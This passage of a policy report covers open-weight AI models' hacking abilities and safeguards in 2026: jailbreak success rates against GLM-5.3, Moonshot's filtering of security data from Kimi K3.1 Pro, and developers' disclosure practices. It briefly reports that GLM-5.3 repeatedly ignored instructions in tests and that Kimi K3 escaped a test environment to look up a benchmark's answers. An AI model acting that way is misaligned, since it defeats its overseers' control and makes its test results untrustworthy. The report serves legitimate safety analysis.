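A month later, Anthropic researchers tried some simple ways of getting past the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods worked between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had an interest in this result, but independent testers also found the model unusually capable. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Irregular's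 tests it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result from an open model, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

The delay therefore seems to have helped defenders more than it changed the weights. Z.AI gave selected partners the model two weeks before everyone else, and the company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Anthropic had given trusted defenders a longer head start with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that their study of GLM-5.3 came five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

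Two weeks is enough to find many flaws but rarely enough to repair them everywhere, because hospitals and small companies often take months to install a patch.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and published the weights on November 4. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, goes through the company's account of its cyber safeguards. As Moonshot trained the model further, its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily. The company traced this to two sources:

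1. Security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning.
2. Security tasks among the exercises for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and earns rewards for success.

It removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks. It then measured the effect with a private test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the target run code of its choosing. The software's usual defences were on.

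| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the figures for K3 and DeepSeek's model.

The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks for the unfiltered version to 19% for the released one. But the released version still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, compared with 57.2 points higher for the unfiltered version, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement.

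Few developers, open or closed, publish a comparison like this between versions with and without a safeguard. This one shows that a developer can remove some hacking ability and still have a model that is strong at programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%.

It also suggests why hacking is harder to filter than biology. A model can learn to program without reading about biological viruses, but exploiting a program depends largely on knowing how programs work. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology material that was fairly separate from other subjects, while Moonshot was trying to remove one use of the programming skill its customers pay for.

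The filter may not be very durable either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 learned about hacking in its initial training is probably still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start. Moonshot's two scores don't show how much retraining it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points, but the unfiltered version's higher score shows that training on security data does produce them.

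Moonshot also appears to have relied on the filter rather than on refusals. In AISI's December tests, K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

### Why Moonshot did it

Moonshot's stated rule was that its open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. It added that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, that open access helps people who check old and neglected code, and that such capabilities should spread gradually. There are several other possible reasons:

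| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign scrutiny | British and American testers reported in July that K3's safeguards did not stop attacks, and Washington was threatening sanctions | Washington's main accusations concerned chips and copying, which a filter does not answer |
| China's draft export rules | The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, and officials had consulted companies since June | It appeared only a week before the announcement, too late to shape the training unless Moonshot knew of it earlier |
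| Reputation | Moonshot was preparing a stock listing, and in August K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers | Investors had kept raising the company's valuation despite K3's weak safeguards |
| Principle | Moonshot stated a rule and gave up 9.5 points on its own test | It announced the rule together with a model that already met it |
| Z.AI's example | Z.AI had delayed GLM-5.3 on safety grounds two months before | Moonshot chose a different safeguard and did not credit Z.AI |

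Foreign scrutiny seems most likely to have mattered, because it came early enough to affect training and concerned the same ability that Moonshot then reduced. But no public statement or internal document confirms this, and the reasons are hard to separate.

Moonshot may also have acted partly on principle. It could have announced the filter without publishing the unfiltered score, which invites the criticism that the safeguard achieved little. It also voluntarily reported that a rival's open model scored higher than its own.

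Moonshot's next few releases should give better evidence of why it filters. If the company kept filtering after American pressure eased, principle or reputation would look like a more important reason than scrutiny. If it stopped filtering after China dropped hacking tools from its final catalogue, the Chinese rules would look like the deciding reason.

Moonshot's stated rule is a version of the marginal-risk argument whose baseline rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. AISI describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on AISI's simulations. By that measure, Moonshot kept its promise about the absolute frontier but still extended what people can do with a private copy of a model.

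### What developers publish about their tests

Disclosure has improved unevenly. CAISI noted that Z.AI reported no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI published hacking scores in the model card and warned about them, but the card still gives no safeguard results, such as how often the model refuses to carry out attacks.

DeepSeek added a safety evaluation of R1 when its paper on the model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the weights were released. DeepSeek acknowledged in the evaluation that people could weaken the model's protections by retraining the weights. The evaluation came too late to help anyone decide whether to release or adopt R1, but it gave other Chinese developers a precedent for reporting such tests.

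Among American developers, OpenAI has so far done the most thorough test of a deliberately modified model, in its study of gpt-oss. Google reported in March 2025 that it had checked whether its open model Gemma 3 could help someone make harmful substances and had found a low risk. Those checks were much narrower than OpenAI's.

In Europe, Mistral has worked on tools for companies that run models. Its small open-weight model Shieldstral screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it does as well as models seven times its size (The Next Web). Smaller filters cost less to run, which makes it easier for hosts to protect their services.

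Independent safety grades rose slightly in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices. Between July and December 2025, Z.AI and DeepSeek both went from F to D, while Meta stayed at D. Alibaba entered the list with a D-, and no company did better than C+.

The institute changed some of its criteria between the two editions, so part of the improvement may come from the change in grading. The grades also cover a whole company's policies and disclosures, so they can rise when a company publishes a document, even if its next open-weight model is no safer than the last.

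### Did the safety floor rise?

Open-weight developers' safeguards against hacking misuse probably did not ratchet upward. GLM-5.2 gave anyone who could run it roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, and it never refused to build exploits in CAISI's tests. K3.1 Pro brought roughly the ability of Mythos 5, and it never refused in AISI's tests either. At each new level of capability, the first strong open model was much less protected than the closed models that had reached that level earlier.

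The filter on K3.1 Pro limited the damage a little. An attacker will choose the best model available, so the filter's effect is best measured against DeepSeek V4.1-Flash rather than K3. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the best open model in the comparison, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Without the filter, K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5%. The filter therefore kept 4.8 points of ability from attackers, about half of what it removed from the model. If DeepSeek had used a similar filter, both filters would have been more effective.

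These cases fit neither a downward race nor an upward ratchet. There is no good evidence that any of these developers cut a safeguard because a rival had done so. Z.AI has delayed a major release on safety grounds once, and Moonshot has filtered out hacking data once. But neither safeguard has yet lasted through a second generation of models, and neither company has visibly adopted the other's.

The releases most closely match the outcome in which developers keep different standards while competing for the same users. Seven releases from five companies can't establish much more, especially since governments, customers and the technology were all changing at the same time.

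The tests have also changed. CAISI compared open models on Cybench in 2025, but now treats it as a historical benchmark and relies more on ExploitBench. AISI's newest simulations have stronger defences than the one used to test K3. Testers have to make such changes because a test that every model passes is no longer informative. As a result, scores from 2025 can't be compared with scores from late 2026.

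Scores can differ even on the same benchmark. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench using its own version of the software, while Z.AI reported 24.4% in its model card. This three-point difference is nearly a third as large as the effect of Moonshot's filter on Moonshot's own test. AISI partly avoids the problem by using a fixed set of 70 short tasks for comparisons over time, but nobody has an equally long series of measurements for safeguards.

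Nearly all of this evidence concerns hacking, where testers can check automatically whether an attack worked. Biology is harder to test safely. CAISI's biology questions measured how willingly and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered, but not whether its answers were correct. These tests would not show whether open developers have become much more or much less careful about biological weapons since 2025.
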